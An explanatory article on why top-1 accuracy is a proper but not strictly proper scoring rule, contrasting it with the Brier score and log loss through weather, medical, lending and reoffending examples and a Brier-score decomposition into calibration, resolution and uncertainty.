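# Why top-1 accuracy cannot reward calibrated probability forecasts

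## Probability forecasts, calibration and top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the class a classifier rates most probable is the true one. It is usually just called accuracy, and it is often the first number people report about a classifier. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures they relied on. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences, where more than half of the papers used it.

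Accuracy suits a classifier that names a single class. A *probabilistic classifier* instead gives a probability to every possible class, and doctors, lenders and courts often act on the size of a probability rather than on which class ranked first. Anyone evaluating such a model needs to know whether high accuracy is evidence that its probabilities can be trusted, and whether a forecaster aiming for high accuracy has any reason to report probabilities honestly.

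### From probabilities to an accuracy figure

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, take an example from a well-known data set of iris flowers. A classifier receives the measurements of one flower and outputs 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. To get a label from these three numbers one takes the largest, so the label is setosa. To get an accuracy figure one does this for every flower in a test set, checks each label against the true species, and divides the number of matches by the number of flowers. Write $q_{i,k}$ for the probability that the classifier reports for class $k$ in case $i$, and $y_i$ for the true class. Then

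$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k q_{i,k} = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Here are four invented flowers:

| Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Label | Truth | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | setosa | setosa | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | versicolor | virginica | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | virginica | virginica | 1 |
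| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | setosa | setosa | 1 |

Three of the four labels are right, so accuracy is 75%. The last two flowers count equally toward that score, although the classifier was nearly certain about one and close to guessing about the other.

Top-1 accuracy needs a convention for forecasts in which classes tie for the highest probability. Suppose the forecast is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the true class is the second. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, split the credit, so this forecast scores one half. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, distinguishes three other conventions: credit every class in the tie, credit one of them by a fixed order, or credit none. Ties are rare enough in practice that the choice seldom changes measured accuracy, but the convention has to be specified in proofs about accuracy.

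Current AI systems are ranked with the same arithmetic. *System1-Arena* (2026) compares large language models with newer "decision models", such as Microsoft-Decision-1, which return a probability for each option directly. It includes the Brier score, which measures probability quality, but ranks the models by overall accuracy.

### Calibration and resolution

Silva Filho and colleagues quote an explanation of probability forecasts that the UK Met Office used to give on its website. An 80% chance of rain means that over a long run of days with that forecast, it rains on about 80% of them. A single dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster never said that rain was certain.

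Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. To check this, one groups many forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. The survey reprints 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. For forecasts between 20% and 29%, it rained 7 times out of 31, or 23%, which is about right. For forecasts between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times out of 15, or 53%. Those forecasts look a little low, but with only 15 of them the gap could easily be due to chance.

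With three or more classes, "calibration" can refer to several different requirements. The strictest applies to the whole list of probabilities. For example, among flowers given probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20% for three species, the species must occur in those proportions. *Confidence calibration* is much weaker and requires only that the top probability match how often the top class is right. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that authors who build on the weaker notion don't always notice the difference.

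Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of every 100. A forecaster who knows only this can say "30%" every morning and be calibrated over the long run. But these forecasts don't help someone choose a wedding day, because every day gets the same number. A second forecaster reads the pressure charts and says 70% on 20 of the 100 days and 20% on the other 80. It rains on 14 of the 20 days and 16 of the 80, which still adds up to 30. This forecaster is also calibrated, and these forecasts help the couple choose a day when rain is less likely.

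The chart reader adds *resolution*, which CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, defines as the ability to sort events into groups with different frequencies. A constant forecast of the long-run frequency has no resolution. A forecaster can also have resolution without calibration. Someone who says 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one is giving terrible probabilities of rain, but the numbers separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anybody who spotted the pattern could turn them into excellent forecasts.

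A good calibration result alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers, reports other measures alongside calibration error because a model can achieve a small calibration error with uninformative probabilities.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* puts a number on a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If $q$ is the reported forecast and class $k$ occurs, the score is $S(q,k)$. Before the outcome is known, one can still work out the average to expect. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the forecaster believes, or the true ones if somebody knows them. The *expected score* of reporting $q$ is

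$$S(q;p) = \sum_k p_k \, S(q,k).$$

The formula distinguishes $p$ from $q$ because a forecaster may report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. Accuracy also fits this scheme, scoring 1 if the class with the highest forecast probability occurs and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule as the zero-one score.

The two most common alternatives both measure loss, so lower is better. The *Brier score* goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worried that weather forecasters were "hedging", that is, forecasting something other than what they expected in order to do well on the scoring system. For a single event that either happens ($y=1$) or doesn't ($y=0$), the score of a forecast $q$ is

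$$(q-y)^2,$$

and one averages this over all cases. For several classes the score adds up the squared error on each class:

$$\sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. This multi-class form runs from 0 to 2. With only two classes it comes out at exactly twice the one-event form, which is a regular source of confusion when people compare published figures. Brier scores below are in the one-event form unless the text says otherwise.

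*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$-\ln q_{y}.$$

Here is a forecast of 0.7 under each of them:

| | Brier, one-event | Brier, multi-class | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.357 |
| It does not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.204 |
| Expected score if the true chance is 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.611 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. For the one-event Brier score, this gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

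The iris forecast of 70/10/20 works the same way. Its multi-class Brier score is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14 if the flower is setosa, 1.14 if it is virginica, and 1.34 if it is versicolor, the species given the lowest probability. The log losses, in the same order, are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. Accuracy counts setosa as a hit and scores the other two the same, as misses.

Log loss uses only the probability of the class that occurred, so (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) score the same when the first class is true. It is also unbounded. If a forecaster gives zero probability to a class that then occurs, the loss is infinite, and so is the average over the whole test set. The Brier score is bounded. Both rules are *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

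Both forecasters are calibrated, but the chart reader's forecasts have more resolution, so their average Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the forecaster who says 30% every day. Brier gives a similar example with ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. In the multi-class form of the score, those forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

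A single Brier score is easy to overinterpret, however, because even a perfect model can score above zero. Someone who knows that the chance of an event is exactly 0.7 still expects a score of 0.21. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated forecasters who knew every patient's true risk. With risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, their typical score was 0.167. In one patient population, forecasts that were 0.1 too high scored 0.064, while in another, perfect forecasts scored 0.168. The biased forecasts scored far better only because their patients were easier to predict. Comparing Brier scores makes sense when the forecasts cover the same cases, but even then a low score doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated.

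### Reporting 0.7 or 0.99

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and is judged only on accuracy. Reports of 0.7 and 0.99 both name rain as the likelier outcome, so both count as hits if it rains and as misses if it stays dry. Accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.99.

Under the Brier score or log loss, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has an obvious reason not to report 0.99. A failed forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.49 and 1.2 for a failed forecast of 0.7. The question of why to prefer the 0.7 forecast also arises for software with no motives, since somebody still has to choose between a version that outputs 0.7 and one that outputs 0.99.

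For some uses, such as naming a flower, the difference between 0.7 and 0.99 is harmless because both lead to the same action. The difference matters when people act on the probability.

In heart disease, for example, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) recommends a set of risk equations called PREVENT to guide cholesterol-lowering treatment. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) gives the bands for a patient's predicted ten-year risk: 3% to under 5% is borderline, 5% to under 10% is intermediate, and 10% or more is high. These thresholds are all far below 50%, as one would expect where missing a future heart attack is worse than treating someone who didn't need it. For every patient with a predicted risk below 50%, the top class is "no event". A model that predicted 2% for everybody would therefore have the same accuracy as one that correctly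 distinguished the 2% patients from the 12% patients, but only the second model would help decide whom to treat.

PREVENT's estimates also run about 40% to 50% below those of the older equations, so a patient whose estimated risk was 6% now gets an estimate between 3% and 3.6%. According to Guideline Central, a 3% cut-off on the new equations selects about as many US adults for possible statin treatment as a 5% cut-off did on the old ones. If doctors had switched equations but kept the old cut-off, many patients would no longer have been considered for statins, with no change in their health and hardly any change in accuracy.

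Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, similarly gives loan default as an example of a prediction where a probability is typically more useful than a yes or no. Suppose a default costs the lender an entire $10,000 loan. The expected loss is $200 on an applicant with a 2% chance of default and $2,000 on one with a 20% chance. Both applicants get the label "will repay", but a lender who charged them the same interest would be charging one of them the wrong rate.

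The stakes are highest when the decision is about someone's liberty. In England and Wales, the *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3.3* for prison and probation staff defines the risk of reconviction as the probability that a person will offend again and be brought to justice for it. *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, by the civil liberties campaign group Statewatch, reports that such risk scores inform bail, sentencing and the type of prison to which a person goes. Risks of 55% and 95% both yield the label "will reoffend", but a court deciding on bail could reasonably treat them very differently. When the Ministry of Justice revalidated its tools, it examined both their calibration, meaning how accurately they predict reoffending rates for groups of offenders, and their resolution, meaning how well they distinguish people at high risk from people at low risk.

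## Testing whether accuracy rewards honest probabilities

One can test whether a scoring rule rewards honesty by fixing the forecaster's beliefs, calculating the expected score of every possible report, and seeing which reports score best. For accuracy, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Proper and strictly proper

Take a scoring rule on which higher is better, and write $S(q;p)$, as before, for the expected score of someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$. The rule is *proper* if

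$$S(p;p) \ge S(q;p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } q,$$

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. For a loss such as the Brier score, the inequality points the other way. Under a proper rule, then, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. Under a strictly proper rule, every dishonest report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

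The condition has to hold for every belief $p$, so a rule is *improper* if, for even one belief, a dishonest report has a better expected score than the honest one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call a rule "semi-proper" if an honest report gets the best expected score but some other report does equally well. They write that a proper measure "cannot be fooled", because an incorrect model can't beat the correct one in expectation. If the measure is only semi-proper, though, an incorrect model can still match the correct model's expected score.

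### Two possible outcomes

Suppose again that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Any report above 0.5 yields the label "rain", which is right with probability 0.7. Any report below 0.5 yields "dry", which is right with probability 0.3. At exactly 0.5 the two labels tie, and splitting the credit gives 0.5. Expected accuracy is therefore

$$A(q) = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } q > 0.5 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } q = 0.5 \\ 0.3 & \text{if } q < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

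Within each of the two ranges, the value doesn't depend on $q$, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The honest report of 0.7 gets the highest possible value, but so do reports of 0.51 and 0.99.

The 0.7 example generalizes to any belief $p$ other than one half. Expected accuracy is $p$ for reports above one half and $1-p$ for reports below, so reports on the same side of one half as the belief do better. The honest report is always on that side, which makes accuracy proper, but accuracy is not strictly proper because every other report on that side does equally well.

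The Brier score behaves differently. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term, $p(1-p)$, is the same for every report. The first is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at $q=p$. For log loss the expected value is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, whose slope is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. This is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so again there is one best report. Here are all three for a belief of 0.7:

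| Report $q$ | Expected accuracy (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.950 |
| 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.254 | 0.701 |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.210** | **0.611** |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.294 | 1.389 |

The rules can even rank two bad reports differently. A report of 0.99 scores far better than 0.49 on accuracy but worse on both of the other rules, because it is farther from 0.7.

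More data doesn't help accuracy tell these reports apart. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) ask students to compare two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict a long run of independent events with the same chance. Alice has the chance right and Babur has it wrong, and the exercise is to explain why Alice must come out ahead in the long run. With a chance of 0.7, and with Babur believing 0.99, she does come out ahead on the Brier score, by about 0.08 per event. On accuracy she never does. Both of them name the likelier outcome every time, so they are right on exactly the same occasions and their scores are identical after ten events or ten million. (The exercise therefore needs a strictly proper rule, although the notes only ask for a proper one.)

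Accuracy rewards a forecast for being on the right side of one half. A forecast on the wrong side lowers expected accuracy by $|2p-1|$, which is 0.4 for a belief of 0.7 and 0.02 for a belief of 0.51. A forecaster who cares about accuracy therefore has some reason to find out which outcome is likelier, and a stronger reason when one outcome is much likelier than the other, but no reason to report how much likelier it is.

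### More than two classes

With many classes, let $t(q)$ be the class that report $q$ ranks first, with some fixed order to break ties. The label is right with probability $p_{t(q)}$, so this is the expected accuracy, and it can't exceed the largest of the believed probabilities:

$$A(q) = p_{t(q)} \le \max_k p_k.$$

An honest report ranks the most probable class first and so achieves the maximum expected accuracy, but so does any other report that ranks the same class first. Ahmadian uses this argument, with losses instead of rewards, to prove that top-1 accuracy is a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule.

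Possible forecasts divide into regions, one for each top class, and expected accuracy is constant within each region. If a forecaster believes the class probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), expected accuracy is 0.5 in the first region, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The first region contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). It also contains (0.51, 0, 0.49), which assigns the second class zero probability even though the forecaster thinks it is more likely than the third.

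If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, changing each probability by less than $m/2$ cannot change the top class. The iris forecast of 70/10/20 has a margin of 0.5, so each of its three probabilities could be off by almost 0.25 without affecting accuracy.

Forecasts in which classes tie for the highest probability form the boundaries between regions. With three classes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the ties lie on three line segments that meet in the middle and have no area. With more classes, the ties still have one dimension fewer than the space of forecasts, so they fill no volume. Everywhere else, a small enough change to the forecast leaves accuracy unchanged.

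The tie rule still affects whether accuracy is proper. Gneiting and Raftery's zero-one score splits the credit equally, so the expected score of a tied report is the average of the believed probabilities of the tied classes. That average can't exceed the largest of them, so the score stays proper. If every tied class gets full credit instead, a forecaster can report the same probability for all classes and score 100% whatever happens, which makes the score improper. Giving no credit for ties also fails, but only for forecasters whose most likely classes are tied. Someone who believes (0.5, 0.5, 0) earns nothing by reporting it, but has an expected score of 0.5 if they raise either 0.5 slightly.

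Ahmadian found the full-credit convention in software released with a published metric that adds a penalty to the Brier score for every misclassification. In a test with 13 classes, reporting equal probabilities scored better under the published penalty than reporting the actual belief for 2,999 of 3,000 randomly drawn beliefs. He notes that this did not harm any reported experiment, but ties do occur before training, when outputs saturate, and in low-precision arithmetic, so it is worth checking what an accuracy function returns for a model that gives every class the same probability.

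### The convexity criterion

Gneiting and Raftery give a general test that shows geometrically why accuracy falls short. With two outcomes, we can plot the expected score against the belief $p$. Each fixed report gives a straight line, because its expected score is an average of two fixed numbers with weights $p$ and $1-p$. The best expected score at each belief is the upper edge of these lines.

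Under accuracy there are only two lines that matter. All reports above 0.5 share the line $p$, and all reports below 0.5 share the line $1-p$. Their upper edge is a V, with its lowest point at $p = 0.5$:

$$G(p) = \max(p, 1-p).$$

Under the Brier score, with the sign flipped so that higher is better, each report has a different line. The upper edge of these lines is the smooth convex curve $-p(1-p)$, and the line for a report of 0.7 touches it only at 0.7. Under accuracy, the line for the same report lies along the whole right arm of the V.

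The theorem concerns $G(p) = S(p;p)$, the expected score of honest reports. A function is *convex* if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, and *strictly convex* if it is always below. Provided that scores are finite, except perhaps when a class given zero probability occurs, a rule is proper exactly when

1. $G$ is convex, and
2. for each report $q$, the line of its expected scores touches $G$ at $p=q$ and nowhere rises above it.

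The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is also strictly convex. With more than two classes, the lines become planes and the theorem is otherwise the same. For accuracy, $G(p)$ is then $\max_k p_k$, which is convex but not strictly convex.

Suppose a forecaster who has been saying 0.7 finds a pressure reading that splits those days evenly into days when the probability is 0.6 and days when it is 0.8. Expected accuracy stays at 0.7, because honest forecasts score 0.6 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half. The expected flipped Brier score improves by 0.01, from −0.21 to −0.20, which is the average of −0.24 on the first half and −0.16 on the second.

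A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $q$ loses $S(p;p) - S(q;p)$ in expected score. For the multi-class Brier score, this loss is the squared distance between the two forecasts, $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$. For the zero-one score, it is $\max_k p_k$ minus the average probability under $p$ of the classes that $q$ ranks first, which is zero for every $q$ whose single top class is also the most probable under $p$.

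### A rule that punishes honesty

Being proper is still worth something, as a comparison with the *linear score* shows. This rule pays the forecaster $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. It looks reasonable, since it pays more for putting more probability on what happened. The expected payment is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q.$$

For a belief of 0.7, the expected linear score is $0.3 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is the reported probability. The score increases with $q$, from 0.58 for an honest report of 0.7 to 0.70 for a report of 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, so the linear score is improper.

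One minus the linear score is the absolute error, $|y-q|$. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) identifies the linear score with two measures from machine learning, the mean probability rate and the mean absolute error. The linear score is also the expected accuracy of a system that picks its answer at random according to its stated probabilities, which matters for the training methods discussed later. Gneiting and Raftery show that the problem also affects forecasts of continuous quantities. Someone who believes that a quantity follows a standard normal distribution expects a linear score of 0.28 for reporting that distribution, and nearly 0.40 for concentrating the whole forecast in a tiny interval around zero.

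The linear score also shows why the convexity theorem needs its second condition. An honest forecaster's expected score is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is strictly convex. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that this is the same curve as for the Brier score, up to a constant and a change of scale. But the line for a report of 0.7 crosses the curve instead of touching it from below, so the rule isn't even proper.

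Brehmer and Gneiting then show how to make an improper rule proper. For each report, they work out what a forecaster with that belief should say to get the best expected score, and they score that instead. Under the linear score, the best thing to say is always 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the belief. Rounding every report this way and then applying the linear score gives accuracy. Accuracy is proper because the rounding already exaggerates every report, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating first. The rounding is also why the score depends only on which side of one half the original report is on.

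### Thresholds other than one half

All of this assumes that the label is the more likely class. With two outcomes, people often use a *decision threshold* other than 0.5, acting as if the event will happen only when its probability is above that threshold. If they then count correct labels in the usual way, accuracy becomes improper.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a forecaster believes the event has probability 0.4. An honest report is above the threshold, so the label is "event", which is right with probability 0.4. A report of 0.2 would change the label to "no event", which is right with probability 0.6. Reporting honestly therefore lowers the forecaster's expected accuracy by 0.2. For any belief $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is $1-2p$. When the threshold is above 0.5, honest reporting lowers expected accuracy for beliefs between 0.5 and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for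 example, someone who believes 0.55 does better by reporting 0.65.

Van Calster and colleagues regard this as normal in medicine. Of the 32 performance measures they assess, they find all the classification measures, including accuracy, improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition). Their running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. The more extensive operation is commonly recommended at an estimated risk of 10% or more. If a woman's true risk is 30%, a correct estimate puts her above the threshold and labels her tumour malignant, which is right with probability 0.3. A model that wrongly estimated her risk at 5% would label the tumour benign, which is right with probability 0.7. Counting correct labels at the 10% threshold therefore favours a model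 that wrongly puts every woman with a risk between 10% and 50% below the threshold, even though the more extensive operation is recommended for these women.

The contradiction comes from combining a threshold that treats the two errors unequally with a count that treats them equally. A 10% threshold makes sense only if missing a cancer is about nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but accuracy counts each as one error. Using the same weights in both places fixes this. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) penalizes a false alarm by $2\theta$ and a miss by $2(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the penalties are 0.6 for a false alarm and 1.4 for a miss. The forecaster who believes 0.4 now has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for reporting honestly, compared with 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 for reporting 0.2.

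The weighted rule is proper at every threshold, and at a threshold of one half it is the ordinary error rate. But it isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the reported probability falls. Averaging such rules over all thresholds, as the Brier score does, gives a strictly proper rule.

### Is accuracy "improper"?

Sources disagree, confidently on both sides, about whether accuracy is a proper scoring rule. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both sides mostly advise against using accuracy to judge probabilities, but it leads people to repeat a false claim about what accuracy penalizes.

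The best-known source for the claim that classification accuracy is improper is the biostatistician Frank Harrell. His blog post, originally titled *Damage caused by classification* (2017), called accuracy "an improper scoring rule". Brehmer and Gneiting replied that it is proper, "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere", citing Harrell's posts in a footnote. In the same passage, they agreed with him that misclassification error has serious limitations as a performance measure. The current version of the post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, has "improper" in its title, but its text now calls accuracy "not a strictly proper scoring rule". Harrell's companion post, *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), still warns that choosing "an improper accuracy score" such as the proportion classified correctly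 will produce a bogus model.

Brehmer and Gneiting are mathematically right about the usual case, where the threshold is one half. By Harrell's own definition, a rule is proper if the true probabilities optimise it, and they do optimise accuracy, along with many false ones. In his main example, Harrell simulated 400 people whose outcomes depended on age and sex, fitted four models, and found that the one that ignored sex had the highest accuracy. Including a strong predictor seemed to make the predictions worse, which is a good reason not to select models this way. But the example doesn't show that accuracy is improper, because propriety concerns expected scores, and a worse model can score higher by chance in a sample of 400. A model with the true probabilities would have at least tied for the highest expected accuracy.

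Harrell's other complaint, that accuracy is discontinuous, still holds. Moving one prediction from 0.0001 below the threshold to 0.0001 above it changes the score by $1/n$, while moving another from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't change it.

A third position is that the question makes no sense. In a 2018 forum thread, *Is accuracy an improper scoring rule in a binary classification setting*, someone pointed out that papers and forum posts contradicted each other. The statistician Stephan Kolassa replied that a scoring rule takes a probability and an outcome, whereas accuracy takes a label and an outcome, so accuracy is "not even a scoring rule" until somebody specifies how to turn probabilities into labels. This is a fair point, and it explains much of the confusion. Accuracy is a proper rule if the threshold is one half, as Kolassa agrees, but improper if the threshold is 0.6, as in a second answer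 in the thread. Someone who says "accuracy is improper" with medical thresholds in mind may well be correct.

With a threshold of one half, accuracy seems to remain proper even when the outcomes aren't independent and identically distributed, although Kolassa writes that it becomes improper then, and cites Harrell's example. Expected accuracy on a test set is the average of the expected accuracies on its cases, whether or not the cases are independent. An honest report maximises the expected accuracy on each case, and therefore the average.

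Roitman (2026) still uses the loose wording in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, stating that accuracy "is not a proper scoring rule". He argues that when 80% of emails are spam, a filter that gives every email a probability of 0.8 can have the same accuracy as one with much more informative probabilities. This tie supports only the weaker claim that accuracy isn't strictly proper. Lorentzen (2025) is more careful in *SLEP025*, a proposal to stop using accuracy as the default score for classifiers in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. The reasons given were that accuracy "is not a strictly proper scoring rule" and that the library had built a 50% threshold into it. The proposal would have switched the default to a rescaled Brier score over several releases, but its status is "rejected".

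### What happens when something else rewards confidence

A forecaster judged on accuracy loses nothing by reporting honest probabilities, and may do so out of habit or conscience. But accuracy gives the forecaster no incentive to stay honest when another motive favors a different report. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and a manager who likes decisive forecasts gives a small bonus of $0.02q$ for reporting a probability $q$ of rain.

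Under accuracy, the expected total for reports above one half is

$$0.7 + 0.02q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The forecaster should claim to be certain. The size of the bonus is irrelevant, since $0.000001q$ would lead to the same report.

Under the Brier score, the forecaster wants to maximise the bonus minus the expected loss,

$$0.02q - (q-0.7)^2 - 0.21.$$

The slope is $0.02 - 2(q-0.7)$, which is zero at $q = 0.71$. In general, a bonus of $bq$ moves the best report from $p$ to $p + b/2$. The manager would have to offer a bonus of $0.6q$, thirty times as large, to make this forecaster claim certainty. Under log loss, the $0.02q$ bonus moves the best report slightly less at this belief, to about 0.704.

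| Report | Expected accuracy plus bonus | One minus expected Brier score, plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.7102 | 0.7641 |
| 0.70 | 0.7140 | 0.8040 |
| 0.71 | 0.7142 | **0.8041** |
| 0.99 | 0.7198 | 0.7257 |
| 1.00 | **0.7200** | 0.7200 |

Forecasters can also have an incentive to report lower probabilities. If high forecasts are embarrassing when they fail, and this imposes a penalty of $0.02q$, the best report under the Brier score is 0.69. Under accuracy, the best report is as close to 0.5 as the forecaster can get without losing the label "rain". Accuracy still discourages changing the label. A forecaster who believes 0.4 and receives the original bonus would raise the report to just under 0.5 but no further, because crossing 0.5 would reduce expected accuracy by 0.2 and add only about 0.01 in bonus. This bonus can change the label only for beliefs within 0.005 of one half.

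Accuracy cannot incentivise calibrated probabilities because it gives the same score to all reports with the same top class. Other factors determine which of those reports a forecaster gives. For software, these could include leftover effects of training or a designer's preference for bold outputs. Unlike the linear score, accuracy doesn't push forecasters away from honesty. It doesn't help gradient-based training either, because its slope is zero.

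The same sensitivity can work in favour of honesty. Ahmadian proves that adding any proper rule to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule. So if a target adds the Brier score to accuracy with any positive weight, honesty is the only best report, as long as nothing else affects the forecaster. If something else does, the size of the weight matters. When the Brier score has weight $w$ and the belief $p$ is above one half, a bonus of $bq$ moves the best report to $p + b/(2w)$, or to 1 if that is smaller. With a bonus of $0.02q$ and a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.71 for a weight of 1, 0.80 for a weight of 0.1, and 1 for a weight of 0.02.

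## Finding what accuracy discards

Expected accuracy depends only on which class a forecast ranks first, so forecasters of very different quality can have the same accuracy. Scoring those forecasters by other rules shows what accuracy leaves out.

### Three forecasters with the same accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients have had a disease that may return. The true risk of its return is 0.60 for 500 of them and 0.95 for the other 500. If the outcomes match the risks exactly, the disease returns in 300 patients from the first group and 475 from the second, or 775 in all. Forecaster A reports each patient's true risk, B reports 0.775 for everyone, and C reports 0.99 for everyone.

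All three forecasters give every patient a probability of returning above one half, so all three predict "returns" for all 1,000 patients and are correct for 775 of them.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60 or 0.95 | 77.5% | 0.144 | 0.436 |
| B: always 0.775 | 77.5% | 0.174 | 0.533 |
| C: always 0.99 | 77.5% | 0.221 | 1.044 |

A doctor relying on B would know how many relapses to expect but not which patients to watch most closely, while one relying on C would expect 10 patients to stay well when 225 do.

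### Splitting the Brier score

B and C have different faults, and some algebra separates them. Sort the cases into groups that received the same forecast. In group $g$, let $q_g$ be the forecast, $f_g$ the share of cases in which the event happened, and $w_g$ the group's share of all cases. The average Brier score within the group is

$$f_g(1-q_g)^2 + (1-f_g)q_g^2 = (q_g-f_g)^2 + f_g(1-f_g).$$

This is the same identity as for a single believed probability, with an observed frequency in its place. Now average over the groups, and write $\bar f$ for the overall frequency of the event. The spread of the group frequencies around $\bar f$ is

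$$\sum_g w_g(f_g-\bar f)^2 = \sum_g w_g f_g^2 - \bar f^2,$$

which means that the average of $f_g(1-f_g)$ equals $\bar f(1-\bar f)$ minus that spread. The whole score is therefore

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(q_g-f_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(f_g-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error is zero when each forecast matches the frequency of the event in its group. Resolution is larger when event rates differ more between groups, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of someone who always reports the overall frequency. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits Sanders with separating out calibration error in 1963 and cites Murphy's 1973 paper for the three-part version.

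In the example, uncertainty is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.1744 for every forecaster. The frequency in each of A's two groups differs from the overall frequency by 0.175, so A gains 0.175² = 0.0306 from resolution. C overstates the overall frequency by 0.215, so it loses 0.215² = 0.0462 to miscalibration.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0306 | 0.1744 | 0.1438 |
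| B | 0 | 0 | 0.1744 | 0.1744 |
| C | 0.0462 | 0 | 0.1744 | 0.2206 |
| D | 0.1225 | 0.0306 | 0.1744 | 0.2663 |

A fourth forecaster, D, can tell the two groups apart but swaps their numbers, reporting 0.95 for patients whose risk is 0.60 and 0.60 for those whose risk is 0.95. D's accuracy is also 77.5%, and D has the worst Brier score of the four. But D's resolution is the same as A's, so replacing each of D's numbers with the frequency seen in past records (recalibration) would recover A's forecasts exactly. Recalibrating C's forecasts would only produce B's, because C gives every patient the same number and so doesn't distinguish those at higher risk.

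A quick check for miscalibration is to compare the average forecast with the overall frequency. This catches C, whose average is 0.99 against a frequency of 0.775, but misses D, whose average equals the frequency.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error, because it then scores better than always reporting the overall frequency. Only A meets this criterion. C and D would have scored better by reporting 0.775 every time.

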